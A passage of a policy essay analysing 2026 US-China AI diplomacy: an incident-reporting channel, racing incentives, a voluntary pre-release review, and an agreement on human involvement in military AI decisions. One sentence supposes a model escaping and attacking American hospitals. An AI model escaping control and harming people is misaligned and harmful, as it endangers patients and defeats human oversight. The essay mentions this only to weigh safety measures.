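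Both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents after Xi's visit to Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements. The two are almost identical, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither statement defines an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

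Such a channel could still be valuable. If a Chinese company's model escaped and attacked American hospitals, a quick warning might persuade the US government that the attack was an accident and not an act of war. But the channel would do little to reduce racing pressure. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, competitors hold back because they can see whether their rivals are speeding up, which they could not learn from a warning about an accident.

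Trump distanced himself from closer cooperation almost immediately. On 26 September he said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states and finds that a state that is well ahead is easier to persuade to pause than the one behind it. Trump treats the lead as a reason not to pause. His position is consistent with the model if he thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely or would not be very bad, and he has called fears of human extinction a hoax.

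Trump's administration has asked American developers for some caution. KSL reports that a June 2026 executive order asks them to submit certain frontier models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. If every laboratory took part, none would fall behind another American one, but the review is voluntary, so a laboratory in a hurry can skip it. KSL also cites a September poll in which 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, so Trump's position is not simply a response to public demand for speed.

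In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This exchange would not make either country fall behind in the race, and better tests could make both countries' models safer. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either country to slowing down.

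At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could "control or stifle" AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep the technology under human control. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on. Bessent reported the main result the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The agreement he described covers any major military operation, so it is broader than the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

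The agreement could prevent a dangerous haste in which each army gives AI more control because it fears the other army's AI will react faster. Its value depends on details that Bessent did not give. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is technically involved in every decision but has little time to judge each one. Neither country can easily inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. The agreement does not cover how laboratories train or test their models, and Bessent said American laboratories still had to stay ahead.

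Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said the two sides may prefer to make progress first on easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That might help a little if they are in a trust dilemma over AI, but neither government would learn from a farm trade deal how fast the other country's laboratories are working.
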